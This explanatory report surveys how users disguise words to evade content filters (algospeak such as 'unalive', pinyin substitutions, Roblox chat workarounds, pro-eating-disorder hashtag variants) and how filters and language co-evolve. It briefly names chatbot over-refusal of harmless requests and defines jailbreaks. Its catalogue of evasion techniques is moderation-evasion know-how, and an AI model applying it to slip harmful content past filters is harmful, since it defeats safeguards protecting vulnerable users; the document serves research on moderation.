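# How harmless users evade content filters, and how filters and everyday language change each other

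## What is benign evasion, and how can it change what a filter sees?

Benign evasion is changing the wording of a message to get past a filter that was not meant to stop that message. A filter here is any automated system that blocks, hides, demotes or refuses text, from a list of forbidden words to a large language model that classifies posts as allowed or forbidden. The deployer is the organisation that runs the platform or AI model and its filter. Most people know benign evasion from social media, where users write "seggs" for "sex", but players also respell words in game chats, and chatbot users reword harmless questions that the chatbot declined to answer.

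The use of "unalive" in place of "suicide" on TikTok shows how benign evasion works and how it can change everyday language. TikTok's guidelines bar posts showing, encouraging, "normalizing" or glorifying behaviour that might end in self-harm or suicide. *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok* (Grant-Allen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prohibition extends to hashtags such as #suicide. A support group for bereaved families on the platform would need the word but could not know whether the filter would distinguish its posts from ones that encourage suicide, so its members would write "unalive" instead. Readers would understand at once, and other users would copy the word. The Daily Beast's *Gen Z Won't Let TikTok Stop Them From Talking About Suicide* reported nearly 10 million views for the "unalive" hashtag, on videos that ranged from stories about psychiatric hospitals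 and uplifting advice to jokes about minor annoyances. The word has since spread into speech. A therapist in Washington, D.C., told CKPG Today, in *Online, ‘unalive’ means death or suicide*, that clients say it and similar euphemisms aloud.

By then anyone can use the new word, including people who do encourage suicide. The deployer can either leave "unalive" alone and risk letting harmful posts through, or penalise it as it did "suicide", which penalises the support group's posts again and leaves the group needing another word.

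Real hashtags look similarly mixed. In June 2023, Grant-Allen and colleagues sampled videos from the ten most-viewed TikTok hashtags they found on self-harm and suicide. Four of the ten were misspellings or sound-alikes, such as #suicideawarness and #sewerslideawerness, with more than 1.1 billion views between them. The final sample of 188 videos included recovery messages and memorials, but also gallows humour and some videos that glamorised self-harm. Correctly spelled tags such as #suicideprevention were also in the top ten, so a good part of the disguise may have been unnecessary. Some of the misspellings may also have been accidental.

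### Whose evasion is benign?

This report classifies evasion by the message, regardless of the technique. Evasion is benign if the writer changed the wording because of a filter, real or imagined, and the deployer would not want the post removed after reading it in full and knowing its context. If the deployer would want it removed, the evasion is malicious.

Technique alone cannot show whether evasion is benign, because harmless and malicious users use the same methods. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) describes attackers who disguise words by replacing letters with look-alike characters. A gay teenager who writes "g@y" is using the same technique. In *Among the New Words*, the linguists Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) describe TikTok users who respell racial terms to talk about racism, and add that people with racist views may use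 the same emoji and creative spellings.

On social media, the technique is usually called algospeak. Users adopt altered spellings, substitute words, emoji and sounds to avoid automated moderation. A coded term is a word or symbol that stands in for another, such as "grape" for "rape". Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, define algospeak by its two audiences. The writer changes the surface of a message so that human readers can still recover the meaning but an automated system is less likely to detect it. They call this an inversion of classical cryptography, which tries to keep out human eavesdroppers but lets machines process the message. The definition doesn't require the writer to be harmless, and they model the writer as a malicious actor who wants the widest possible reach.

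People coin ordinary slang for fun or to mark who belongs, not to get past a filter. Algospeak can also mark who belongs. Hughes and colleagues argue that it keeps some people in the loop and others out, and they compare it with older secret vocabularies such as thieves' cant. That seems to conflict with the view of Fillies and colleagues that algospeak shuts out machines and not humans, but each description fits some of the vocabulary. Almost anyone can read "seggs", while "accountant" for "sex worker" means nothing to a reader who has not heard of it. Algospeak can also become ordinary slang. A teenager who types "unalive" in a private message to a friend is probably just using a familiar word, not evading anything.

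A dog whistle is a phrase with an innocent meaning for the general public and a second meaning for a chosen group. It hides the second meaning from people, so it would be useful to its author even on a platform with no filter. One community can use both dog whistles and filter evasion. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes posters who replace letters in banned terms with symbols, which is a plain case of malicious evasion, and who also post pictures of deer and fawns, which members interpret as praise of frailty and outsiders see only as animal pictures.

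The test is hard to apply in some cases. The Daily Beast quotes a tweet that reads "Side profile makes me want to commit unalive". Few readers would take it as a sign of crisis, but a rule against "normalizing" suicide could cover it. If the deployer intends its rule to cover such jokes, disguising one is not benign evasion in the sense used here, even if the person joking is harmless. Moderators will disagree about which cases are benign, so any count of benign evasion will depend partly on whose judgment it uses.

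Some users change their wording because they are wrong about the rules. Hughes and colleagues point out that platforms publish no list of forbidden words, so users guess, and they avoid related words as well as the sensitive word itself. Some even censor themselves on Tumblr, which, according to the linguists, does not monitor text. These cases still count as benign evasion because users' beliefs about the rules change their wording, whether or not those beliefs are true.

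"Benign" here means benign by the deployer's standard, which may be a bad one. Under state censorship, for example, when a Chinese user disguises criticism of the president, many people would see no harm in it, but the evasion is not benign by the test above because the filter exists to stop that message.

With chatbots, the penalty is usually a refusal. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The term applies whatever the user's purpose, so some jailbreaks are benign evasion too.

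### Before algospeak

Users have evaded filters for as long as filters have existed. Early internet forums and game chats used word filters that replaced forbidden strings of letters with asterisks, often regardless of context, so that "classical" became "cl***ical". Users put a symbol in the middle of a word to get it through, and administrators added the new spelling to the list or punished the evasion itself. On one forum for the game *Myst*, the filter masked part of the harmless word "manuscript", and members adopted the masked version as a swear word. Leetspeak, which writes "leet" as "1337", developed on the bulletin boards of the 1980s. One theory holds that it began as a way around text filters there; *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* gives a related hypothesis, that hackers used it to keep their material out of keyword searches. Under Chinese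 censorship, filtering and evasion have gone on for years at a much larger scale. By 2017 the blacklists of Chinese mobile games held more than 180,000 keywords, with no central list from the authorities, and users responded with puns and near-homophones. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a phrase meaning "narrow-necked bottle", which sounds like the name Xi Jinping. The word "algospeak", a blend of "algorithm" and "speak", dates from around 2021. It reached a wide public in April 2022 through an article by Taylor Lorenz in *The Washington Post*, which already gave "unalive" as an example. Language Log's *Algospeak* excerpts the article.

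### How a filter reaches a decision

The simplest filter is a word list, which only checks whether a text contains a forbidden string. Most modern filters are classifiers, programs that learn from examples. People label a large set of texts as harmful or harmless, and training adjusts the program until its output roughly matches their labels. The classifier then converts each new text into numbers and uses them to calculate a score, say between 0 and 1. A higher score means the text more closely resembles the harmful examples. If the deployer sets a threshold of 0.8, the filter removes a post that scores 0.83 but leaves up one that scores 0.78. Many deployers use several thresholds, such as a lower one for showing a post to fewer people and a higher one for deleting it.

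If "suicide" appeared mostly in harmful training examples, it will raise a text's score, though the surrounding words can lower that score. A word that was absent from training, as "unalive" once was, may barely change the score, so substituting it can work but may stop working after the next round of training.

A filter can err by flagging a harmless text, which is a false positive, or by missing a harmful one, which is a false negative. The table gives invented counts for a filter that receives 100,000 posts.

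| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,980 (false positives) | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful posts that the filter flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 900 of 2,880, or about 31%. More than two thirds of the flagged posts are harmless, even though the filter flags only 2% of all harmless posts.

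The reason is the base rate, the share of all posts that are harmful, which in the table is 1%. Harmless posts are so numerous that the 2% the filter wrongly flags outnumber the harmful posts it catches. If the base rate were 10% and the filter stayed the same, precision would rise to 83%. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall but lowers precision, because the filter flags more of everything. A deployer that worries most about missed harm will accept many false positives, and the people whose harmless posts are flagged have the best reason to start respelling their words.

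### How much the machines remove

Nearly all video removals on TikTok are now automated. The company took down about 188.3 million videos worldwide between April and June 2026, according to its latest enforcement report, summarised in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). That was about 0.4% of the more than 42.2 billion videos that users published in the quarter. Automated systems removed 183,344,707 of these, or 97.4% of the videos taken down, the highest share so far. In the third quarter of 2024, they removed about 120 million of 150 million. It is not clear whether the 2026 total includes the United States, where a separate company took over TikTok's operations in January. That company issues its own enforcement reports, according to Hutchinson's *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (2026).

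TikTok also reinstated about 6.3 million videos after appeals in the same quarter, equal to 3.3% of removals. IT-Online's figures for the first quarter of 2026 are 8.8 million reinstatements and 184 million removals, or 4.8%. TikTok (2026) cites a restoration rate below 5% in late 2025 as evidence of its accuracy. The rate is some evidence about false positives, but it probably understates them, since a wrongly removed video counts only if its maker appeals and wins. It also leaves out videos that TikTok kept up but showed to fewer people, and it doesn't measure how much harmful material the filter missed or whose videos were removed. Kendra Calhoun, one of the linguists behind *Among the New Words*, told the University of Illinois that no public statistics on TikTok's moderation could settle which communities lose the most posts.

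At this scale, even a low error rate gives many people a grievance. Each of the several million reinstatements a quarter can lead a user to conclude, correctly or not, that a particular word caused the removal.

### When the mix changes, and when the meaning does

A filter's input distribution is how often each kind of text reaches it. Developers build the filter using text from one period and run it on text from a later one, and benign evasion can change the input distribution between those periods.

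Distribution shift changes how often a text *x* arrives, *P*(*x*), but not the chance that it is harmful, *P*(harmful | *x*), so each text keeps its correct label. The arrival of "unalive" was mostly a shift of this kind. A message of support written with "unalive" is as acceptable as the same message with "suicide", and a post urging someone to "unalive" themselves is as harmful as its plain version. The filter now receives many texts of a kind that was rare or missing when its developers trained it.

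The effect on the filter depends on who changes their wording. Suppose a word list flags every post containing "suicide", and 1,000 such posts arrive each day, 50 of them harmful. Precision is 5%, and recall on these posts is 100%. Now suppose the writers of 500 harmless posts switch to "unalive", while the writers of harmful posts don't. The list flags the remaining 500 posts, including all 50 harmful ones, so precision doubles to 10% and recall stays at 100%. If the deployer then adds "unalive" to the list, it will flag 500 more harmless posts and no more harmful ones.

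Suppose instead that half of each group switches. The list still flags 500 posts, but only 25 are harmful, so precision stays at 5% and recall falls to 50%. Adding "unalive" to the list would now catch the other 25 harmful posts, along with 475 harmless ones. The deployer would at first see 500 fewer flags a day in either situation, and could tell the two apart only by reading a sample of the "unalive" posts.

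In concept drift, *P*(harmful | *x*) itself changes, so the correct label for the same text changes too. "Grape" is the clearest case. Before people used the word to mean "rape", a comment threatening to "grape" somebody was nonsense, and a moderator would have been right to allow it. Once readers understand the new meaning, the same comment is a threat of sexual violence, and the moderator should remove it. A deployer can also cause concept drift by rewriting its rules.

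Distribution shift and concept drift need different remedies. After a distribution shift, the old labels are still right, but the filter needs examples of the new kinds of text. After concept drift, some of the old labels are wrong, and a classifier that keeps training on them will keep allowing the threat. Someone has to find and relabel those examples one at a time, because the new meaning of "grape" doesn't affect most posts about fruit. A survivor's post that uses "grape" to describe an assault doesn't break the rule under either meaning.

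## How do people disguise their words, and why?

People can hide a word from a filter by changing its letters or sound, or by replacing it with another word. In *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023), the linguists Calhoun and Fawcett sorted the methods TikTok creators use into seven categories, which Hughes and colleagues list with examples.

One of the most widespread ways to disguise a word is to replace letters with numbers or symbols, or to break the word up with spaces. Creators also change a sound ("seggsy" for "sexy"), build a new word from familiar parts ("unalive") or swap in a different word ("accountant" for "sex worker"). Some switch the first sounds of two words, so that "smoke weed" becomes "woke smeed". Others play with the spelling, for example by reading the abbreviation LGBT as "leg booty". Still others choose a word with the same number of syllables and the same stress,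 such as "cornucopia" for "homophobia".

One disguise can lead to another. Creators wrote "le$bian", a text-to-speech voice read the dollar sign aloud, and "le dollar bean" became a term of its own. In the same way, "SA", short for "sexual assault", became the verb "essayed".

The table groups the methods by what the audience sees or hears. The last column is only a rough guide, because a reader who knows the topic can guess more.

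| Technique | Example | Can an outsider understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling | "droogs" for "drugs" | Usually |
| Symbols for letters | "qu33r" for "queer" | Usually |
| Sound-alikes | "jello slide" for "genocide" | Sometimes, more easily aloud |
| Substitute words | "swimmers" for vaccinated people | Rarely |
| Abbreviations | "SH" for "self-harm" | Only if the topic is clear |
| Emoji | an ear of corn for "porn" | Sometimes |
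| Bleeped speech | a tone over a spoken word | Usually, from the rest of the sentence |
| Gestures | a bent wrist for "gay" | Only if they know the gesture |

Bleeping works on sound much as an asterisk works on text. *@lgosp3@k* explains that bleeping removes the recognisable word that might trigger a filter. The audience then fills the gap.

A publisher with a broad audience has good reason to choose disguises that are easy to read. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle publishes in 32 languages, and its audience development manager, Erika Marzano, said that TikTok flags some of its videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team therefore uses symbols, numbers and asterisks, but avoids substitute words because they can be specific to one language or group, according to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. But readable disguises may offer less protection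 from filters. When Fillies and colleagues tested increasingly heavy disguises, both detection and understanding fell, though they used language models as readers, not people.

### What TikTok creators believe about the filter

*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug and Yurechko, 2023) reports on interviews with 19 TikTok creators in June and July 2022. The researchers first collected 70 examples of algospeak from news stories and social media posts, then searched TikTok for each one. They wrote to 198 creators who had used them and interviewed those who agreed. The 19 creators had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers, and their subjects included sex education, books, comedy and pole dancing. Fifteen of them lived in the United States.

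Most of the creators thought that software looked for keywords in on-screen text, captions and hashtags, so they disguised written words and often said the real ones aloud. Several suspected that TikTok scanned speech as well. One sex educator whispered words such as "vulva", and another told viewers to use "rubber bands" on their "eggplant". Some creators also added the words "fake body" to videos of people in light clothing, believing that the label would stop TikTok from mistaking the video for nudity.

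These beliefs came partly from experience. Most of the creators had received at least one formal notice that a video broke TikTok's rules, and some had lost videos or been temporarily blocked from posting. A queer creator who used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed sense said that TikTok always removed it as hate speech. Another creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said that TikTok flagged a video containing the word "harassment" as harassment, but left a similar one up when she partly masked the word. The creators complained that the filter ignored context, punished some videos for no apparent reason, left up worse ones, and treated Black, disabled and LGBTQ users unfairly.

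Five of them also suspected shadowbanning, in which a platform shows a post to few or no people without telling its author. Three others doubted that TikTok did this. They thought some creators blamed a hidden penalty when a video drew fewer views than expected. One of the three called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

The creators mostly wanted to stop worrying about the filter. Several said their audiences found algospeak funny, but six found having to use it frustrating. One complained of spending more time dodging the filter than making genuine and helpful videos. The researchers concluded that TikTok should give more weight to context.

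The team recruited people because they used algospeak, so the interviews cannot show how common these beliefs are among TikTok users. The claim that the removed videos were harmless also comes from the creators themselves. Still, the interviews explain well why someone with nothing harmful to say might disguise a word. A creator can lose a video, or a whole account, over a word the audience would have understood in context.

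People also disguise words for reasons other than avoiding filters. Calhoun and Fawcett found that the practice had spread to posts at little risk of removal, where creators used it to be inventive, comment on society or signal their politics. Some of those posts are just wordplay, but a filter receives the same text whatever the motive.

### Altered captions in 200,000 Chinese videos

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) measures what creators actually write, rather than what they tell interviewers they do. It examines 200,913 Chinese "movie-recap" videos, in which a narrator retells the plot of a film, usually with captions. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels and were all posted before 2025. Seventy-three of the channels also had accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they generally had many more followers. Zhao therefore thinks the creators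 chose their wording mainly for platforms in China and reused the same videos on YouTube.

The genre suits the question because films contain plenty of violence and sex, and because the narrator speaks the ordinary word while the caption shows the altered one. Zhao looked for only one technique, replacing Chinese characters with letters from their spelling in Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese sounds in the Latin alphabet. In a video about *The Hobbit*, for example, the caption showed the two-character word *jingling* ("elf") as its first character and the letter "L".

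To find such cases, Zhao used software that reads text from video frames, then gave the captions to a version of the language model GPT-4o fine-tuned on 20 examples. The model picked out suspicious strings and suggested the original words. Zhao checked every suggestion by hand, going back to the full caption or the video when the meaning was unclear, and kept 2,067 altered terms. A few were still ambiguous, such as one that could mean either "kill a person" or "dead person". The method misses emoji, omitted words and nicknames such as "Uncle Hat" for the police, so its counts are a lower bound.

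Nearly 80% of the channels altered at least one term, but only about 15% of the videos contained an altered term. Zhao then calculated an alteration rate, the share of a term's appearances that creators disguised. Words about killing had the highest rate, at 5.5%, followed by poison and drugs (4.3%), weapons (3.5%) and death (3.2%). A minority of creators did much of the altering; 30% of the channels had a rate above 10%.

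Creators also disguised words such as "first" and "most" more than 10,000 times, though these words have no obvious link to violence or sex. Zhao traces this to China's advertising law, which forbids absolute claims such as "the best". Platforms enforce the law against merchants, but people who were only retelling films seem to have applied it to themselves.

To infer other motives, Zhao used Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators use to check text for risky words before posting. Zhao restored the original words in the captions, ran a random 5% of the text through both tools and recorded the reasons listed for each warning. The most common reason was uncivil or violent language in Cizhua (21% of warnings) and a possible breach of advertising law or a known penalty case in Check51 (33%).

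The tools are weak evidence of what creators were thinking. At least one tool flagged 61 (36%) of the 171 altered words in the sample. The creators had also left most of the flagged words unaltered, including the words behind 3,116 of Check51's warnings. Zhao points out that companies selling these tools have a reason to exaggerate the danger. The tools may be better evidence of how beliefs spread, since a creator who pays for a warning about "first" will probably take it seriously.

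Overall, creators altered words less often in videos with an advertisement worked into their own narration, although Zhao had expected creators with more money at stake to be more cautious. Across 142,036 videos from 70 channels, the alteration rate was 1.3 percentage points lower in videos with such an advertisement, after allowing for caption length, followers and likes. For the 189 most frequently altered terms, the regression table shows a drop of 3.1 points, but Zhao describes it in the text as a rise.

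Compared with other videos that the same channels posted on the same day, videos with advertisements had a lower alteration rate for words about drugs (2.6% against 5.4%) and police (1.3% against 3.3%), but a higher one for words such as "most" (3.0% against 2.2%) and words about blood (3.4% against 2.9%). Zhao suggests that creators with a sponsor concentrate on the words that platforms have explicitly warned about. The result for "most" fits this well, because advertising law applies directly to sponsored videos. Medical words fit less well, because Douyin warns about them too, but their alteration rate was nearly the same with and without advertisements.

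The association between sponsorship and plainer writing doesn't show that sponsorship is the cause. Only 498 of the videos had embedded advertisements, and they came from 26 channels, so a few creators' habits could account for much of the pattern. Zhao also compared channels before and after their first advertisement and found no significant change.

Zhao's dictionary contains hardly any disguised references to Xi Jinping or to LGBTQ subjects. Zhao suspects that creators avoid these subjects entirely because they expect severe penalties. Any count of altered words leaves out people who chose to say nothing, which also changes what the filter receives.

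### How Weibo users compare

Users of the Chinese platform Weibo disguise their words in similar ways, with some additions. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2022) analysed 526 survey responses, nearly all from Weibo users, and listed 14 strategies. Many have a close match on TikTok, including sound-alike characters, abbreviations, emoji, code names and symbols between characters. The list also includes pinyin, the technique that Zhao counted.

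Several other strategies move the message out of the text. Users turn their words into an image, then rotate it or scribble over it. Some publish a harmless post and put their real message in a comment or in the post's edit history. Others use satire, which may need no unusual spelling. Respondents thought satire, abbreviations and sound-alikes worked best, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether they did. The researchers also drew up the list of strategies from their own years on Weibo.

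Chinese users risked punishment as well as lost views. When asked why they censored themselves, 61% mentioned avoiding account suspension and 48% mentioned avoiding a police summons. A Chinese survey company took down the researchers' questionnaire after two days because it was politically sensitive, and Weibo suspended two of the researchers' accounts for sharing it.

The sample was far from typical, as 80% of respondents were women, 70% were aged 18 to 24, and many found the survey through the researchers' own accounts. Much of what they disguised was also political speech, which falls outside benign evasion. But people disguise apolitical speech too. Ye and Zhao (2023), in *I know it's sensitive*, interviewed 22 Weibo users and found eight ways of recoding words, some of which had apolitical uses. In Lerner, Marsh and Li's (2026) interviews and collected comments, members of Chinese fan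 communities described working around censorship to carry on with their hobby.

### Are the feared penalties real?

TikTok certainly removes many videos by mistake, since it later reinstates millions of them. It is harder to tell whether it also quietly hides harmless posts because they contain a particular word.

There is some evidence that TikTok has secretly suppressed posts. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) cites leaked documents, published by the German site Netzpolitik in 2019, showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately limited the reach of videos featuring disabled people. *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024) cites Calhoun and Fawcett's view that TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts on contentious subjects. There is also direct evidence that TikTok restricted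 certain coded terms. When the interviewers searched for their 70 examples in 2022, three, including "sewer slide" and "ouid" (for "weed"), brought up a warning or a crisis helpline instead of videos.

None of this proves that an ordinary post loses viewers because it contains the word "sex" or "suicide". The leaked documents concerned who appeared in a video, and respelling a word would not have helped those people. Blocking searches for a term is different from penalizing every post that contains it.

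A TikTok spokeswoman suggested to *The New York Times* in November 2022 that users might be overreacting. Douyin's vice-president, Liang Li, has said that the platform's restrictions on wording apply to online selling and not to ordinary users. He called the supposed need to write "mi" ("rice") for "money" a rumour spread by unofficial guides to Douyin. Creators can't inspect the filter, so they have little reason to believe either company, and Zhao found them disguising words that Douyin officials had said were allowed.

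Ungless and colleagues surveyed 627 people in the UK, recruited in 2023 and 2024, who had posted on TikTok. Only 12.8% said that TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14.1% believed it had suppressed something they posted. The questionnaire listed very few views as a possible sign of suppression, so the 14.1% probably includes some people whose videos were merely unpopular.

Respondents' beliefs often didn't match their own experience. Nonbinary respondents, for example, were more likely than men to think that TikTok's algorithm censored posts about social justice, although none of them reported losing such a post. They may have formed this belief from other people's stories, or from penalties on other platforms, and it could still be true. Disabled respondents did report more removals and suppression than others, even after the researchers allowed for how often they posted on controversial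 topics. But self-reports can't establish whether TikTok treated similar posts differently.

An experiment could test whether using a particular word reduces a TikTok video's views. Ungless and colleagues suggest adapting a method from political scientists who studied censorship in China by posting material themselves and observing what happened to it. On TikTok, researchers could publish pairs of videos that differ only in one word, from many accounts, and compare their views. They would need many pairs because a video's audience varies so much for other reasons.

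Fear of being filtered changes the posts a filter receives in the same way whether or not the fear is justified, because people choose their words before the filter acts. Suppose that 1,000 posts a day contain the word "sex" and the filter allows all the harmless ones. A false rumour that it blocks every post with the word then persuades the writers of 400 harmless posts to use "seggs" instead. The filter now receives 600 posts with "sex" and 400 with "seggs", as it would if the rumour were true.

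The rumour might even be self-fulfilling. Of the posts that still contain "sex", 8.3% are now harmful, up from 5%. If the deployer retrains its classifier on those posts, the classifier may penalise the word more heavily than before.

Creators are unlikely to discover this mistake through experience. Someone whose "seggs" video does well can credit the spelling, and will never find out how the same video would have done with "sex". A plainly worded video that does badly seems to confirm the rumour.

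### How common is it?

The best-known figure comes from a 2022 poll, which Alexandra Levine reported in *Forbes* that September. Nearly a third of American social media users said they had used workarounds to get past filters. The figure is now four years old and depends on what people remember and will admit. It also counts someone who typed "unalive" once the same as someone who disguises every caption, and doesn't separate harmless users from harmful ones.

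More recent research has not replaced it. Ungless and colleagues asked their British respondents which disguises they had used, but their paper reports only the answers about censorship. Zhao's figures are newer and come from actual captions, but Zhao chose the genre because its creators were especially likely to disguise words. People who make videos about pets or cookery may do it much less.

Harmful posts contain disguised words too. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) reports coded terms in at least 11% of potentially harmful videos involving teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, another Chinese video app. This figure and Zhao's 15% can't show whether harmless creators disguise their words more often, because the teen-video researchers counted coded terms in titles, captions, on-screen text and speech, whereas Zhao counted Latin letters in captions.

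How common disguise appears also depends heavily on whether one counts channels or individual appearances of words. Most of Zhao's channels disguised something, but adding up the topic counts gives only about 90,000 disguised appearances out of 3.3 million, or 2.7%. Even words that creators sometimes thought too risky to write nearly always appeared in the captions in their ordinary form.

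## What happens to language when a filter is tightened?

Blocking a word can set off a cycle in which some users invent a new form, others copy it, and the deployer eventually blocks that too. Formal models treat this as a repeated game between writers and the filter. There is good evidence that blocking a word leads to new spellings. The evidence for the later steps is weaker, and much of it comes from people whose posts the platform meant to block.

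### Instagram's ban on pro-eating-disorder hashtags

In 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders, such as #thinspo, #thighgap and #anorexia, banning some and putting a content warning on others. In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied how users responded, using about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They searched for strings similar to 17 restricted tags, checked the results by hand and found 672 variants, an average of about 40 per tag.

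Georgia Tech's summary of the research, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), reports that communities that used these variants showed 15–30% more participation and support for disordered eating. Their posts also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often. In the full headline, the university adds that banning words "makes it worse".

The study can't support that headline because it had no control group. Instagram was growing quickly in those years, so these communities might have grown as much, or more, without the ban. The most committed members may also have been the most likely to learn the new spellings. If so, their posts would have drawn more responses under any tag.

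*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, addresses part of this problem by comparing 2,416,259 of the Instagram posts with 4,043 posts from Twitter, which had not restricted the tags. Variants appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts and 15.0% of the tweets. Their share rose by about 13 percentage points on Instagram after the ban but did not change significantly on Twitter. The Twitter sample is small and the two sites had somewhat different users, but the comparison makes it likely that the ban caused much of the respelling.

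Some of the variants were ordinary words rather than disguises. Stewart and colleagues measured each variant's distance from the original tag by counting the letters a user would have to add, remove or replace. The most common variants at a distance of one included #bulimic and #eatingdisorders. The 51.9% figure therefore overstates how many people were disguising their tags.

Variants further from the original spelling became more common over time. After allowing for how long each person had been posting, the odds that a post contained a variant four changes away rose by about 4% a week, while the odds for variants one change away fell slightly. This is consistent with users moving further and further from the blocked spelling. However, the two most common tags four changes away were #secret_society123 and #secretsociety_123, so the popularity of one group's name could explain much of the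 rise.

Stewart and colleagues also tested the link between variants and engagement by comparing posts from the same person. Posts with a variant received no more likes or comments than that person's other posts, though more distant variants were associated with slightly more likes. The higher engagement that Chancellor and colleagues found may therefore be due more to who used the variants than to the variants themselves.

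Most of this evasion was not benign, because Instagram meant to stop posts that encouraged eating disorders. The researchers also excluded posts with recovery hashtags such as #anorexiarecovery, which left out many of the people most likely to have used the restricted words harmlessly. The two papers show that a determined community can get around a ban by respelling words, but not whether people in recovery did the same or stopped posting.

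### What Roblox players do after a block

On Instagram, a user might not have known that a tag was restricted until a search for it failed. On Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, the chat filter replaces blocked text with hash signs, so players can tell within seconds whether their text was blocked.

For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded video of the public chat in four Roblox games during 2024 and 2025 and used software to turn it into text. They report 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, about 4.3%. (The paper's figures for the individual games add up to slightly different totals, which give 4.6%.) The share of messages masked ranged from 3.0% in *Adopt Me!* to 6.3% in *Berry Avenue*.

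These percentages show how often the filter acted, not how often players wrote something harmful. The researchers saw only the hash signs, so they could not count the false positives among the masked messages.

To find out how people respond to a block, the team read 12,612 messages from 94 users, each with at least seven masked messages. They chose users from all four games and kept reading until further users revealed no new techniques. Players most often split a message over several lines, as one did by writing "numbe" on one line and "r" on the next. Others changed the spelling, turned digits into words or rearranged the sentence. Some tested the filter's limits by trial and error. When the filter masked the name of a chat app, one player tried an abbreviation, complained about the hash signs and then described how the name began and ended.

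Some of these players may have meant no harm, including one who rearranged a sentence to share a first name. Even this may not count as benign evasion, because a children's platform has reason to block personal details. Other players used the same techniques for insults, sexual remarks and requests for contact details.

The study by Kaushik and colleagues can't show how common benign evasion is on Roblox. They deliberately chose people whose messages the filter had often masked, because they expected such people to evade it more. Someone who gave up after one masked message would not be in the sample, and neither would someone who always wrote "n@me" as a precaution and never triggered the filter. They also didn't observe a change in Roblox's rules. Their evidence is about how users respond to a single block, and users could respond differently to a stricter filter.

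### How a new spelling spreads

A workaround that one player invents for one conversation has little effect on language. A coded term becomes common only if other people copy it.

On Instagram, newcomers did much of the copying. Stewart and colleagues found that people were most likely to use variant spellings when they first joined the community, especially if they stayed for more than ten weeks. Individuals drifted back towards standard spellings over time, but the community as a whole used more variants because each wave of newcomers used more than the last.

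The researchers suggest three possible reasons why new members used extreme spellings. They might have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag as their own. Or many of them might not have been new. Instagram may have banned their earlier accounts, and they may have returned under new names and taken more care. If so, some of what looked like imitation was the same people learning from experience. The researchers could not check this because they could not link accounts to people.

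Research on ordinary slang helps explain how imitation works. Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026), in *From Utterances to Networks*, tracked slang in 54 Reddit communities using comments from 2008 to 2018. For each term, they looked at who used it in one month and how many people first used it the next month. Terms spread more when their users connected otherwise separate parts of the community, and less when their users had many direct contacts. A tightly knit group may use a word constantly without passing it on to anyone else.

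If coded terms spread in the same way, a creator whose viewers belong to many different circles would do more to spread "seggs" than a close group of friends who all use it. But Wang and colleagues did not study words that people use to avoid filters. They also took their terms from glossaries compiled by moderators, which leave out most of the slang that failed.

Once a variant is popular, the deployer can block it too. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* describes how users in pro-eating-disorder communities respond to bans on respellings such as "th!nsp0" by inventing others or taking over innocent tags such as #3D, read as "ED" for "eating disorder". A platform can block "th!nsp0" and affect almost no one else, but blocking #3D would also hide posts about three-dimensional modelling. Stricter blocking can therefore push people towards disguises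 that are harder to ban. The paper proposes a new dataset and doesn't count how often this happens, so the evidence for this shift is mostly expert description.

### How "unalive" left TikTok

"Unalive" has the best-documented history of any coded term, and as a verb it started as a joke. According to Grammarphobia's *To unalive, or not to unalive* (2024), the adjective dates to at least 1812 and usually meant "unmoved" or "unaware". The earliest example Grammarphobia found of the verb meaning "kill" is from a 2013 episode of the cartoon *Ultimate Spider-Man*, in which Deadpool announces a plan to "unalive" an enemy and explains that he can't say "the k-word". Fans turned the scene into memes, but the word stayed fairly obscure for years.

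Grammarphobia's first TikTok example of "unalive" is from 10 January 2021, when a user wrote of being so embarrassed that "i just want 2 unalive myself". By October of that year, another user was asking, far more seriously, what it means to have a plan to unalive yourself. The American Dialect Society named "unalive" its Euphemism of the Year for 2021. Just over 300 people attended the online meeting where it held that year's vote, on 7 January 2022, according to the society's *2021 Word of the Year is "Insurrection"*, so people who follow new words had noticed this one within a year of Grammarphobia's first example.

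The first dated reports of offline use come a little later. In July 2023, CKPG Today carried an Associated Press story about Emily Litman, who taught English as a second language in New Jersey. When her pupils lost their phones, they complained aloud that they felt "so unalive". Litman said that they didn't use the word "suicide" and might never have heard it, so for them "unalive" may not have been a disguise for a word they knew.

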